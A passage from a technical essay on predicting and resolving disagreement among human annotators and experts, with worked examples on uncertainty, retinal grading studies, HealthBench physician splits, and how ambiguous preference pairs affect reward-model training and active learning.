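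A forecast of disagreement can flag a photograph that doctors are likely to grade differently, but it doesn't indicate whether discussion would settle the difference. In one example, the doctors all gave one photograph grade 1 and disagreed widely about another, but after discussion the consensus was grade 1 for both.

### Asking language models how people would split

A developer with no repeated labels could ask a language model what share of people would approve an output. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 60 ways, varying the model's size, the form of the question, and whether the model reasoned first. The items were posts labelled for hate speech, posts labelled for emotion, and HelpSteer2 response pairs.

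Asking for a percentage worked better than sampling ten answers and counting them, giving a higher correlation with the variance of human labels in 95% of the paired comparisons. Writing out reasoning first usually helped ordinary chat models. But reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics, did worse than chat models on items that divided people, and making them reason for longer did not clearly help. In a sample of 40 items on which the two types gave different predictions, the reasoning models mostly assumed that everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way, while the chat models considered people's different backgrounds. The models tested date from the time of DeepSeek-R1, so newer ones may behave differently.

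Disagreement was hardest to predict for preferences between chat responses. On randomly chosen HelpSteer2 pairs, the best correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.23. Two small models trained on thousands of human labels had correlations of 0.003 and 0.020, although one of them reached 0.55 on hate speech. These correlations are low partly because the variance of a handful of labels is a rough measure of disagreement.

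The models' predictions were of little use, as the pairs with the most disagreement show. Between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority on these pairs, so always answering "50%" would give an error of at most 17 percentage points. The best language model was off by 18 on average. The small trained models were off by only 9 or 11, but they could barely tell high variance from low, so they were probably predicting values near the middle for most pairs.

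Ni and colleagues point out that forecasting disagreement well is a different skill from being well calibrated. If 60% of people choose a label and a model assigns 100% probability to that label being the majority's choice, its confidence is justified. But 100% would be a poor forecast of agreement, because 40% of people chose another label.

Another inexpensive signal is whether different language models give different labels. Across 14 annotation studies, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with each other much more on texts that divided human coders. It measured disagreement with the same formula that Raghu and colleagues used for doctors. But separately built models also disagree when some of them don't know the answer, as they did on TriviaQA. Disagreement between models is therefore a reason to look at an output, but it doesn't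 show whether the output is ambiguous or some of the models don't know the answer.

A language model's scores can't replace human labels on outputs that people disagree about. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.43 with human preference ratings over 500 pairs, but at only 0.25 on the 60% that people disagreed about most. Part of this drop is unavoidable because the average human rating is less stable where opinions vary.

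### Predicting each judge's answer

All these forecasts describe a group of judges as a whole. The survey by Xu and Jurgens covers models that predict how each annotator would label an item, from which a developer can calculate the disagreement in any panel. One design gives every annotator a separate small output layer on top of a shared text model. It suits a stable team whose members have each labelled many items. Another represents each annotator $j$ by a learned list of numbers $e_j$, and combines it with the representation $h_i$ of item $i$:

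$$p(y_{ij} \mid h_i, e_j) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\phi(h_i, e_j)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a learned function. Annotators with similar habits get similar lists, so the model can learn from thousands of people who each labelled a few items. Jury Learning, a 2022 system of this type, also uses demographic information. It predicts individual votes and lets the developer choose the composition of a jury. A third group of models predicts the whole distribution of labels directly. These models are usually trained with the ordinary loss on individual labels plus a penalty for the distance between the predicted and observed distributions.

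Predicting each person's verdict gives information that a group forecast lacks. Suppose a model predicts that two physicians each have a 95% chance of approving an answer and two others each have a 5% chance. The mutual-information score is 0.714 bits, as for proof step A, but here it measures how much the verdict depends on who gives it. If all four had a 50% chance, the score would be zero, because every physician's verdict would be equally unpredictable. In the first case, the developer can ask one physician from each side to explain their reasons.

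These models need labels linked to individual annotators, and many published datasets omit that link. Demographic details are a weak substitute. Xu and Jurgens report that such details explain little of the variation in labels on many tasks, and that predictions for a small group may amount to stereotypes. Prompting a language model to answer as a person of a given background has the same weakness, and the results change with the wording of the prompt.

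A forecast also depends on whose labels the model learned from. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that three language-model judges agreed more often with the crowdworker majority than with the expert majority on MultiPref. For one judge, the difference was clear only after the researchers doubled the sample. A predictor trained on labels from crowdworkers or judges like these may therefore forecast disagreements that experts would not have and miss some that they would.

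Expert disagreement may also be harder to predict from the text. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) studied physicians' judgments of AI answers to health questions. Surface features of the text predicted disagreement with an AUROC of 0.58, embeddings with 0.485, and the quality of the answer with 0.689. Physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality, though the paper describes that pattern as partly mechanical. Most of the variation was specific to individual cases and remained unexplained.

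A developer can test how well a forecast predicts disagreement among their own experts by running it on the outputs from a double-labelled pilot. With 250 outputs and disagreement on 50 of them, an AUROC of 0.65 would have a standard error of about 0.05. That is precise enough to distinguish the forecast from guessing, but not to choose between two methods that score 0.60 and 0.65. The measured AUROC will also somewhat understate the forecast's accuracy, because two experts sometimes agree by chance on a divisive output.

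## Which disagreements experts can settle

If crowdworkers split evenly over an invalid proof step, a model trained on their votes will predict the same split, even though every mathematician would reject the step. So before a developer dismisses an output as ambiguous, someone has to check whether better-qualified judges would also disagree.

### What a split crowd can mean

Some split votes are due only to chance. If 80% of crowdworkers would approve an answer and the developer asks five of them, the vote is three to two about 26% of the time. Even an answer that 90% would approve gets such a vote 8% of the time.

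A larger crowd may also split evenly because its members are guessing, lack a fact about the case, or want different things from the answer.

Crowdsourcing research has moved away from treating every disagreement among workers as bad work. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) argues that disagreement can also signal ambiguous data. In one of the paper's tasks, 15 workers read a sentence from a medical abstract and tick the relations it expresses between two terms. One sentence reports that erythromycin failed to treat syphilis in a pregnant woman, and a careful reader could hesitate between "treats" and "contraindicates".

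Their method keeps the minority answers that a majority vote would delete. If $n_a$ workers chose label $a$, its score is

$$s_a = \frac{n_a}{\sqrt{\sum_b n_b^2}}$$

In one example, workers describe a sound with keywords. Five choose "animal", three "dog barking", two "walking", and one each "echo" and "loud". "Animal" scores 0.79 and "dog barking" 0.47, so "dog barking" remains as a partly supported label, whereas a majority vote keeps only "animal".

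The score depends only on the votes. Suppose seven of 15 workers tick "treats" for the erythromycin sentence. They may have found a second reading, or they may have misunderstood what "failure" means in a medical title, but the score is the same either way. The method filters out workers who constantly disagree with the others, but that can't help when the whole crowd lacks the same knowledge.

### Irreducible for whom

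The idea that uncertainty is irreducible only relative to a particular modeller is older than its use in machine learning. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on risk and reliability in engineering, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees no such way. The label therefore describes the modeller's options as much as the thing being modelled.

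Hüllermeier and Waegeman state this more precisely for machine learning. A learning problem has a description of the inputs, a set of possible labels, a set of models to choose from, and a probability distribution that generates the data. It makes sense to ask which uncertainty would remain with unlimited data only when all of these are fixed. They quote Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's remark that the two concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

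Replacing crowdworkers with mathematicians changes the distribution that generates the labels, and giving a physician the patient's chart changes the description of the input. After either change, a few labels can be enough to settle a disagreement that looked permanent.

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) gives the example of annotators whose answers vary because of their guidelines. A developer can reduce this variation by rewriting the guidelines, although people often call it irreducible. Researchers also disagree about how to classify the errors of a model that is too simple for its task. Kirchhof and colleagues explain that one school counts these errors as aleatoric because more data would not remove them, and another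 counts them as epistemic because a better model would.

The proof in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* uses an example that closely fits crowds and experts. A hidden bit determines the right answer. Observations from one source are fair coin flips regardless of the bit, but a single observation from another source reveals it. If the first source is crowdworkers guessing about a proof step and the second is mathematicians, one mathematician's verdict removes the full 1 bit of uncertainty that remains after a million crowd verdicts.

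The paper also analyzes labels from a mix of mathematicians and a larger crowd. If mathematicians err 10% of the time, learning the hidden bit would remove 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the next mathematician's verdict. When one label in a thousand comes from a mathematician, at least a quarter of those 0.53 bits remains after 780 labels. The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the mathematicians' share, so adding a few experts to a large crowd reduces this uncertainty very little for any one output.

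### More information, or a different question

There is a general reason to expect better-informed judges to be less uncertain. If $Y$ is the right verdict, $X$ is what the crowd sees and $Z$ is what only the expert sees, then

$$H(Y \mid X, Z) \le H(Y \mid X)$$

The difference between the two sides is the mutual information between $Y$ and $Z$ given $X$, which is never negative.

The inequality holds on average but can fail for a single case. Suppose a drafted answer is safe for 90% of patients who match the description in the prompt, which is 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The chart shows a kidney problem in 20% of these patients, and for them the answer is safe only half the time. For everyone else it is always safe. A physician who finds the kidney problem in the chart becomes less certain, going from 0.47 bits of uncertainty to 1 bit. Averaged over all the patients, reading the chart lowers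 the uncertainty to 0.2 bits.

The inequality also requires $Y$ to stay the same, and this condition often fails in expert review. A crowdworker may be judging whether the answer is clear and friendly, while a physician judges whether the dose is prudent. If 90% of the crowd approves and physicians split evenly, the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the two groups answered different questions. Conversely, experts may agree about correctness without settling a crowd's disagreement about tone.

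New information can also turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty without reducing the total. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* shows this with two independent fair bits and a sensor that reports only whether they match. In expert review, one bit could be the house guideline's recommendation for a case and the other the verdict a specialist would give. At first, looking up the guideline doesn't help the developer predict the verdict. If the developer then learns that the specialist departed from the guideline, the verdict is still as uncertain as before, but looking up the guideline would now reveal it.

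### Skill as a multiplier

A simple model captures the case in which experts are just better at seeing a difference that everyone cares about. Liu and colleagues describe it as a common way to allow for annotators of different reliability. It adds one number, $\beta$, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the annotator's skill, which multiplies the gap in reward. If response A's reward is 0.4 points higher, a crowdworker with a skill of 1 picks it 60% of the time, and an expert with a skill of 4 picks it 83% of the time. An annotator with a skill of zero picks A half the time, however large the gap is.

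On this account, one response is better even when a crowd splits 60/40. If each crowdworker had a 60% chance of choosing it and their errors were independent, a majority of 101 crowdworkers would choose it about 98% of the time. Experts reach the same answer with fewer votes, but they are needed only when the crowd does no better than chance.

The model can also help decide which pairs to send to experts and which to crowdworkers. The information that a verdict gives about the size of the gap is $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the annotator picks A. For the gap of 0.4, an expert's verdict carries about nine times as much information as a crowdworker's. For a gap of 2 points, the crowdworker's verdict carries about 20 times as much as the expert's, because the expert picks A almost every time, which reveals very little about how much better A is. Liu and colleagues describe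 methods that therefore choose the comparison and the annotator together.

A single skill number per person is crude, since a mathematician may have a skill of 4 on proofs and 1 on poems. Some of the newer models that Liu and colleagues cover let skill vary with the type of prompt.

The larger problem is that skill changes the size of the reward gap but not its direction, so training makes people more consistent without resolving their differences in taste. Suppose half the poets rate poem A 0.4 points higher than poem B, and the other half rate B 0.4 points higher. Untrained readers with these tastes and a skill of 1 each follow their own taste 60% of the time, while poets with a skill of 4 follow theirs 83% of the time. The overall vote is 50/50 in both groups. But two poets who share a taste agree 72% of the time, compared with 52% for untrained readers, and two poets with opposite tastes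 agree 28% of the time, compared with 48%.

Fitting the skill model to such data gives misleading skill estimates. If 70% of the poets prefer A, the model assigns A a positive gap, and the best-fitting skill for the other 30%, who reliably choose B, is −4. If the software doesn't allow negative values, their skill comes out as zero. The model then treats careful judges with a minority taste like people who click at random, or worse, and their votes lose their weight.

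### What eye specialists settled by talking

Medical image grading offers unusually detailed evidence about disagreement that experts can resolve. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied photographs of the retina graded for diabetic damage on the same kind of five-step scale that Raghu and colleagues used. Three retina specialists graded each photograph alone, then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until all three agreed. Three ophthalmologists (eye doctors) without that extra specialty graded the same photographs separately.

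The table shows the share of photographs with moderate or worse damage that each grader or group caught, taking the specialists' final consensus as the truth.

| Grader | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Single ophthalmologists | 75–76% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 84% |
| Single retina specialists | 74–82% |
| Majority of three retina specialists | 88% |

Individual specialists were barely better than individual ophthalmologists. Voting helped both groups, but 25 of the 210 cases (12%) emerged only in discussion. The specialists' majority had called 22 of those 25 photographs free of any damage.

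A closer look at the photographs could resolve most of the disputes. A retina specialist examined the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. Missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, explained 69 of them. In 39, the question was whether a mark was real damage or an artefact such as dust on the lens, and in 30, whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a bleed. Another 26 disputes were about how extensive the damage was, which is closer to disagreeing about where a grade begins.

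The specialists also disagreed about definitions. Some counted fatty deposits as grounds for referral when they lay within two optic-disc widths of the centre of the retina, although the protocol's limit was one. A single ruling settled this for every photograph it affected. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make seemingly separate events depend on each other, and an unsettled rule has this effect. When fifty disagreements come from one unclear boundary, a single ruling on the boundary is better than fifty separate expert verdicts.

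Agreeing on definitions gave the three specialists a more precise question than doctors normally answer, and all three said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors do in everyday practice. Their consensus is therefore good evidence about grades on the refined scale, but weaker evidence that ordinary doctors were wrong by everyday clinical standards.

The better labels let the researchers measure how much higher-resolution images improved their model. Its AUROC for spotting mild or worse damage rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when judged against the specialists' consensus, but seemed to improve by less than 1% against their majority vote. The researchers needed few of these expensive consensus labels. They used them on 3,737 photographs to choose the model's settings, about 0.2% of the number they trained on.

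This comparison shows that experts can together settle many disagreements that remain after they vote independently. The doctors compared were eye doctors and more specialised eye doctors, so the results do not show how far experts outperform a lay crowd.

### Physicians judging AI answers

Judging text from an AI system is a less clearly defined task than grading a photograph, and physicians disagree about it. HealthBench, a 2025 dataset for evaluating AI answers to health questions, includes many physician verdicts on whether an answer meets one stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports that 186 physicians judged 29,511 such cases and split on 22.5% of them. Since they said "met" 77% of the time, two random verdicts would match in about 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is a little under 0.4.

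A separate panel of physicians had marked which prompts lacked context or had ambiguous wording and which involved questions that medicine has not settled. The split rates differ in a way that few people would have guessed:

| Type of prompt | Share of cases that split physicians |
|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |
| Unsettled medicine only | 13.4% |
| Neither | 13.2% |

Physicians did not disagree more when the medical evidence was unsettled, probably because they can agree that it is unsettled and that a good answer should make that clear. They disagreed more when information was missing, and a developer can often supply that information. The remaining 13% disagreement in the clean cases is about what one would expect if every case had a right verdict and each physician missed it 7% of the time.

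The effect is real but small, because these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Choosing different physicians would not have helped much either. Differences in leniency between physicians account for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The analysis found no benefit from physicians judging cases in their own specialty, but it could easily have missed a benefit because it had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they received.

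The paper also collects figures from fields where trained people stay divided:

| Field | Agreement or disagreement among experts |
|---|---|
| Breast biopsies | 75% agreement overall, 48% for borderline abnormal cells |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | kappa from under 0.20 to 0.79 across 23 diagnoses, and 0.28 for major depression |
| Reading scans in clinical trials | about 30–40% disagreement |
| Clinicians rating AI outputs on medical tasks | intraclass correlation of 0.43, where 1 is perfect consistency |

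For the last item, a panel of language models agreed with the clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with each other, at 0.47. At this level of agreement, that may mean only that the models are more consistent.

Persistent disagreement between experts doesn't always mean that the cases are contested. In another study that the paper cites, pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. If experts contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, values and schools of thought can't explain most of the disagreement. More votes or a better test might help, but one more opinion probably wouldn't. HealthBench can't show which explanation applies to AI answers, because no physician judged the same case twice and 94% of cases had only two judges.

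### Sending crowd-split outputs to several experts

A developer can estimate how much of a crowd's disagreement experts would resolve by sending a random sample of the outputs that split the crowd to several experts, each working alone. The result is hard to interpret because experts who are truly divided still agree some of the time. If each expert's verdict were a coin flip, three experts would be unanimous on 25% of outputs and five experts on 6%. A unanimous panel of three is therefore weak evidence about any one output, and the developer has to compare the rate of unanimity across the whole sample with the rate expected by chance.

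The table gives the expected results for 100 crowd-split outputs under four assumptions.

| What the sample contains | Three experts unanimous | Five experts unanimous | Five experts split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only contested outputs, experts 50/50 | 25 | 6 | 63 |
| Only resolvable outputs, each expert right 95% of the time | 86 | 77 | 2 |
| Half contested and half resolvable | 55 | 42 | 32 |
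| Only outputs on which each expert favours the same answer 82% of the time | 56 | 37 | 22 |

If all 100 outputs were contested, the chance of three experts agreeing unanimously on 34 or more would be less than 1 in 30, so a count that high is evidence that experts can settle at least some. If the count is 55 and experts are right 95% of the time on resolvable outputs, about half of the sample is resolvable, give or take 16 percentage points.

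Three experts can't distinguish the last two rows of the table, for the same reason that a third label added nothing to a pair in the earlier double-labelling example. As in that example, only in the last row would every output gain from a majority vote. Five experts separate the two cases somewhat, mainly through the number of 3–2 splits. With 100 outputs, the difference between 32 and 22 is only about two standard errors, so a developer who needs to tell the cases apart should use more outputs or add the discussion stage that helped the eye specialists.

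That stage should come after the independent verdicts, and a panel judging prognoses or poems should be able to record that it still disagrees, and why. Krause and colleagues' specialists had to talk until they agreed, so no photograph could end up contested. If the recorded reasons show that panelists disagree about what a criterion means, the criterion needs to be improved.

The HealthBench result is a reason to test the effect of added context as well as the effect of expertise. The developer can divide the sample at random, give the experts the original prompt for one half, and add the missing context for the other. With two verdicts on each output, the developer needs about 120 outputs in each half to reliably detect a difference as large as the one between 28.0% and 13.4%. Crowdworkers could judge the same two halves for much less money. If added context settles their disagreements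 too, those outputs did not need an expert.

It also makes sense to include some outputs on which the crowd was unanimous. Every crowdworker may approve a proof step that contains a plausible error, and a sample drawn only from outputs they disagreed on would miss it.

### When experts agree and are wrong

Experts who agree about an output can all be wrong. Suppose three experts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. They are unanimous on 73% of outputs, and a unanimous verdict is wrong about 0.14% of the time. Now suppose they also share a mistaken rule that gives all three the same wrong verdict on 5% of outputs. A unanimous verdict is then wrong about 7% of the time. Adding two more experts with the same training raises this to 8%, because an independent error is more likely to prevent a correct unanimous verdict, while the shared mistake stays unanimous.

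The specialists in the retina study discussed only the photographs they had graded differently. If all three missed the same microaneurysm, the photograph kept its wrong grade and each specialist was scored as correct. The figures for how much damage each specialist caught are therefore probably too high, and the study's design provides no way to measure by how much.

They also agreed on a rule for judging swelling at the centre of the retina, which a photograph can't fully show. Diagnosing it properly usually takes stereoscopic images or a scan that measures depth, so Krause and colleagues used fatty deposits in the photographs as a stand-in. Specialists could all agree about the deposits and still misjudge the swelling.

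Checking whether an answer is correct requires something other than the same kind of expert looking at the same material. A formal proof checker may test a proof step, a biopsy may test the reading of a scan, and a pharmacist trained on different textbooks from the physicians may check an answer about a drug. No outside check exists for a question such as how blunt a prognosis should be, so a panel's agreement shows only what its members believe.

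## Whether to drop, keep or soften ambiguous items in training data

Some outputs remain ambiguous even after several experts have judged them, and the developer must decide how to handle them in the reward model's training data. The developer can drop them, keep one judge's label for each, or collect several labels per output and train on soft labels, which record the share of judges who chose each answer.

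### What the reward model learns from each option

Suppose 60% of poets prefer a rhymed poem to an unrhymed one of similar quality, and the training data contain many such pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rhymed poem should score $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ points higher. The table shows the gap a reward model would learn under different treatments if it can't tell the pairs apart.

| Treatment | Training labels that favour rhyme | Learned gap |
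|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 60% | 0.41 |
| Five labels per pair, train on the share | 60% | 0.41 |
| Five labels per pair, train on the majority's choice | 68% | 0.77 |
| Five labels per pair, drop 3–2 splits, train on the share | 71% | 0.89 |
| Five labels per pair, drop 3–2 splits, train on the majority's choice | 79% | 1.35 |

Single labels give the right gap on average, because 60% of them favour rhyme. Soft labels give the same gap with less noise but take five times as many judgments. They also need no special training method. With the usual cross-entropy loss, training on each of $n$ labels $y_i$ separately is the same as training on their share $s$:

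$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p + (1-y_i)\log(1-p)\big] = -s\log p - (1-s)\log(1-p)$$

The majority vote exaggerates the preference, and a larger panel exaggerates it more. With 101 judges per pair, the learned gap would be about 3.9 points.

Dropping the close votes exaggerates it too, because the remaining pairs are those whose votes happened to be lopsided. The filtering of the HelpSteer2 ratings carries the same risk. Filtering only on the model's predictions, before anyone votes, avoids this bias. But the reward model then gets no labels for the removed pairs, so its scores for similar pairs depend on what it learned from other data. Those scores may be far from neutral, since Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models clearly favour one response even when annotators are sharply split.

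### Filtering by predicted ambiguity

The case for removal is that labels on ambiguous pairs use up budget and add noise. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, built a filter on this reasoning into a method that trains a language model while it collects preferences. Each round has these steps:

1. The language model writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts.
2. An ensemble of 20 small reward heads scores the responses, and each head votes for its favourite. The entropy of the votes measures how much the heads disagree about the prompt.
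3. A threshold, recalculated for every batch, splits the prompts into a high-disagreement group and a low-disagreement group.
4. For each high-disagreement prompt, the method takes the favourite of one randomly chosen head and pairs it with the response whose reward gap from it varies most across the heads. A judge labels this pair.
5. For each low-disagreement prompt, the method takes the pair on which the ensemble's average prediction is most confident, and uses that prediction as the label.
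6. The reward heads train on the judge's labels only. The language model trains on both kinds, using direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

The ambiguity filter applies in steps 4 and 5. It discards any pair for which the members' average entropy exceeds 0.87 bits, the entropy of a 71/29 prediction. If no pair is left, the method skips the prompt. Of the four earlier examples, the filter would keep both proof steps (0.29 bits each) and discard the poem (1 bit) and the essay (0.88 bits).

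The filter is useful here because vote entropy doesn't account for margins. If two responses are nearly equal, tiny differences between heads can split the vote evenly, which sends the prompt to the judge.

The method as a whole saved many labels. The table compares it with SEA, an earlier method that uses the same kind of ensemble, and with plain online training, in which a judge labels a random pair for every prompt. The win rate is the share of comparisons won against GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo is also the grader, and the win rate is corrected for length.

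| Model | AERO | SEA | Plain online training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 27,300 labels, 11.7% | 45,300 labels, 11.5% | 64,000 labels, 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 31,500 labels, 15.3% | 45,300 labels, 14.2% | 64,000 labels, 12.9% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 18,300 labels, 44.4% | 27,300 labels, 44.4% | 38,400 labels, 40.5% |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and did about as well or better. Most of the saving came from choosing prompts by disagreement. When Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the judge at random, the 1-billion-parameter model did worse at every budget they compared. The method's automatic threshold may send more prompts to the judge than necessary. In a single run that sent only the top 15% of prompts, the model did as well with 10,400 labels as it had with about 27,000.

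The ambiguity filter contributed little. Without it, results were almost the same for most of training, and the full method was slightly ahead only in the second half. The filter also removed about 5.5% of the training pairs.

This ablation can't show whether removing ambiguous pairs helps, because the experiment had none. The judge was another reward model, which always gives the same verdict on the same pair, so the true entropy of every label was zero. The filter could discard only pairs that the heads had not learned to judge or that the judge scored as nearly equal. It started after eight rounds of unfiltered labels, discarded the most pairs soon afterward, and settled to 5 to 10 per round by about round 30. Singhal and colleagues explain that the heads made sharper predictions as labels accumulated, which is what happens when ignorance causes the uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues saw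 the same fall in average member entropy on CIFAR-10.

In expert review, the filter could therefore treat unfamiliar proof steps as ambiguous and discard them. Singhal and colleagues leave tests with noisy or real human feedback to future work.

### Ambiguous items and items the model cannot learn

*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) is the usual evidence for removing difficult items. It tested active learning on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, selecting items by entropy, mutual information or diversity did little or no better than choosing them at random.

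To find out why, they trained a model on the whole pool and recorded the probability it gave the correct answer to each question during training. For 25% to 30% of the questions, this probability was low and hardly changed, so the model never learned them. The selection methods chose these questions first and moved on to easier ones only when the hard ones ran out. Selecting by mutual information had the same result, because the networks disagreed about questions that none of them could answer.

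Selection methods again beat random choice when the researchers removed these questions. With half of the pool removed, the methods were two to three times as label-efficient as random choice. Removing a quarter of the pool helped less, and removing a tenth helped least.

Most of the removed questions were probably hard and not ambiguous. Karamcheti and colleagues read 100 of the hard questions from each of two datasets and found that all of them fell into a few clusters:

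| Cluster | Example | Ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in the picture | "What is the first word on the black car?" | No |
| Outside knowledge | "What does the symbol on the blanket mean?" | No |
| Several steps of reasoning | Naming a vehicle on the road that a certain box stands beside | No |
| Underspecified question | "What is on the shelf?", when several things are | Yes |

Anyone who can see the car can read the word on it. The models failed because they could not read text, and a few thousand more answers would not have taught them to. Whether a question is unlearnable in this sense depends on the model, and a later model that can read may learn from the same labels. A developer who removes such items from the training queue should therefore check them again whenever the underlying language model changes, and should keep them in any review meant to catch errors, because the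 model can't be trusted on them.

The removal procedure can't be used to select items either, because it needs the correct answer to every question in the pool. Karamcheti and colleagues used it to explain the failure, and they suggest training a classifier between rounds to separate learnable items from unlearnable ones. An expert-review team could train one on the labels it has already collected.

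### The case for near-ties

The opposite argument builds on the earlier point that, under the Bradley-Terry model, verdicts on near-ties carry the most information. To see why, let $g$ be the reward gap between two responses, $p$ the resulting probability that a judge picks the first, and $y$ the verdict, 1 or 0. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap is $y - p$, and the average square of this slope is the information that one verdict carries:

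$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2\big] = p(1-p)$$

The product $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a judge picks the first response, falls from 0.25 at a tie to 0.0475 when judges pick the first response 95% of the time. After $n$ verdicts, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, so reducing it to half a point takes 16 verdicts for a tie and 84 for the 95% pair.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, turn this into a selection rule that also uses what the model already knows about each pair. They assume a linear reward on top of fixed embeddings, and aim to predict the better response correctly in every pair. For each pair, they compute an estimated gap $\hat g$ and a margin of error $D$, and choose the pair with the largest

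$$D - |\hat g|$$

Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3 points with a margin of 2, and another has a gap of 0.2 with a margin of 1. The first pair's interval runs from 1 to 5, so the preferred response is already clear. Standard designs that aim only to reduce uncertainty would still select it for labeling because its margin is wider. Its score, the margin minus the gap, is −1, compared with 0.8 for the second pair, whose interval includes zero.

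Their main guarantee concerns a more elaborate algorithm, which decides how to divide the labels among pairs. With high probability it identifies the better response in every pair, and the leading term in the number of labels it needs is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\max_{z}\frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}$$

Here $z$ is the difference between the embeddings of two responses, $\theta^*$ holds the true reward weights, and $\lambda$ is the share of labels given to each pair. $H(\lambda)$ is the total information from those labels, with each comparison weighted by its $p(1-p)$. The numerator is the variance of the estimated gap and the denominator is the square of the true gap, so the pair that is hardest to decide determines how many labels are needed. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of labels any reliable method needs. If no true gap exceeds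 3 points, $\rho^*$ is at most about 2.8 times the corresponding term in that bound, although the full guarantee has further terms and constants.

They illustrate the benefit of the simpler rule with $d$ unrelated pairs, one with a small gap $\epsilon$ and the rest with a gap of 1 point. A design that spreads labels evenly needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, up to constants and logarithms, while their design needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, that is about 10,000 labels compared with 200.

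On a public set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, the simpler rule gave more accurate reward models than five alternatives, averaged over 50 runs. The gains were smaller when the researchers used the models to pick the best of eight responses, especially compared with a standard design that ignores how close a pair is to a tie, and some confidence intervals included zero. The smaller gains are plausible because a user who receives the worse of two nearly equal answers loses little, while the rule's objective counts every wrong prediction equally. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should capture fine differences between answers as well as pick the best one.

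### When a tie averages two opposed groups

The near-tie argument and the case for removal conflict only if they concern the same kind of pair. If all judges share one reward and err at random, the formula is right, and a near-tie is valuable because enough verdicts will reveal its small real gap.

The formula fails when the tie comes from two equal groups with opposite preferences, like the annotators in the earlier example who favoured A or B by three points. It assigns each anonymous verdict the maximum information of 0.25, but the developer learns nothing from it about how strongly either group feels. If the developer knows which group a judge belongs to, the verdict does give information about that group's gap, but only 0.045 when the gap is three points.

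Zhao and Jun exclude this situation by assuming one true set of reward weights and no exact ties. Their $\rho^*$ becomes infinite as the smallest gap approaches zero. Even with a gap of 0.1, where 52.5% of judges prefer A, it takes about 1,500 verdicts before a 95% interval typically excludes zero. If judges are evenly divided on a pair of poems, no number of verdicts is enough, and the selection rule would keep selecting that pair after settling every other one.

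The earlier check for inconsistency, asking the same judge twice, also distinguishes the two kinds of tie. A judge who sees the two responses as equal repeats their first choice half the time, while one who favours either response by 3 points repeats it 91% of the time.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) provides some evidence on real crowds. Zhou and Biyik trained reward models for simulated robots and mazes on 60 comparisons per task, chosen either at random or by the mutual-information score. In the main tests, the labels came from one hidden reward with Bradley-Terry noise, so the assumption of a shared reward was true by construction. They tried five ways of representing the model's uncertainty on 12 tasks. Choosing by the score clearly beat random choice for three of them, including an ensemble. The gain was small and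 could have been chance for their own method, and there was none for dropout.

When the labels came from crowdworkers, none of the methods predicted held-out preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to the crowd having several distinct preferences, and say that their method suits a single annotator. Part of the shortfall may be unrelated to selection. The best possible log-likelihood on an evenly split pair is −0.69 (in natural logarithms), while their method reached between −0.22 and −0.29 in tests with synthetic labels. Careless labels would also lower the log-likelihood. The result is therefore consistent with the argument about opposed groups, but other causes could also explain it.

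### Choosing items and labels when judges differ

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* examines how active learning changes if some disagreement is legitimate. It is a conceptual paper without experiments, and it mostly recommends keeping the variation.

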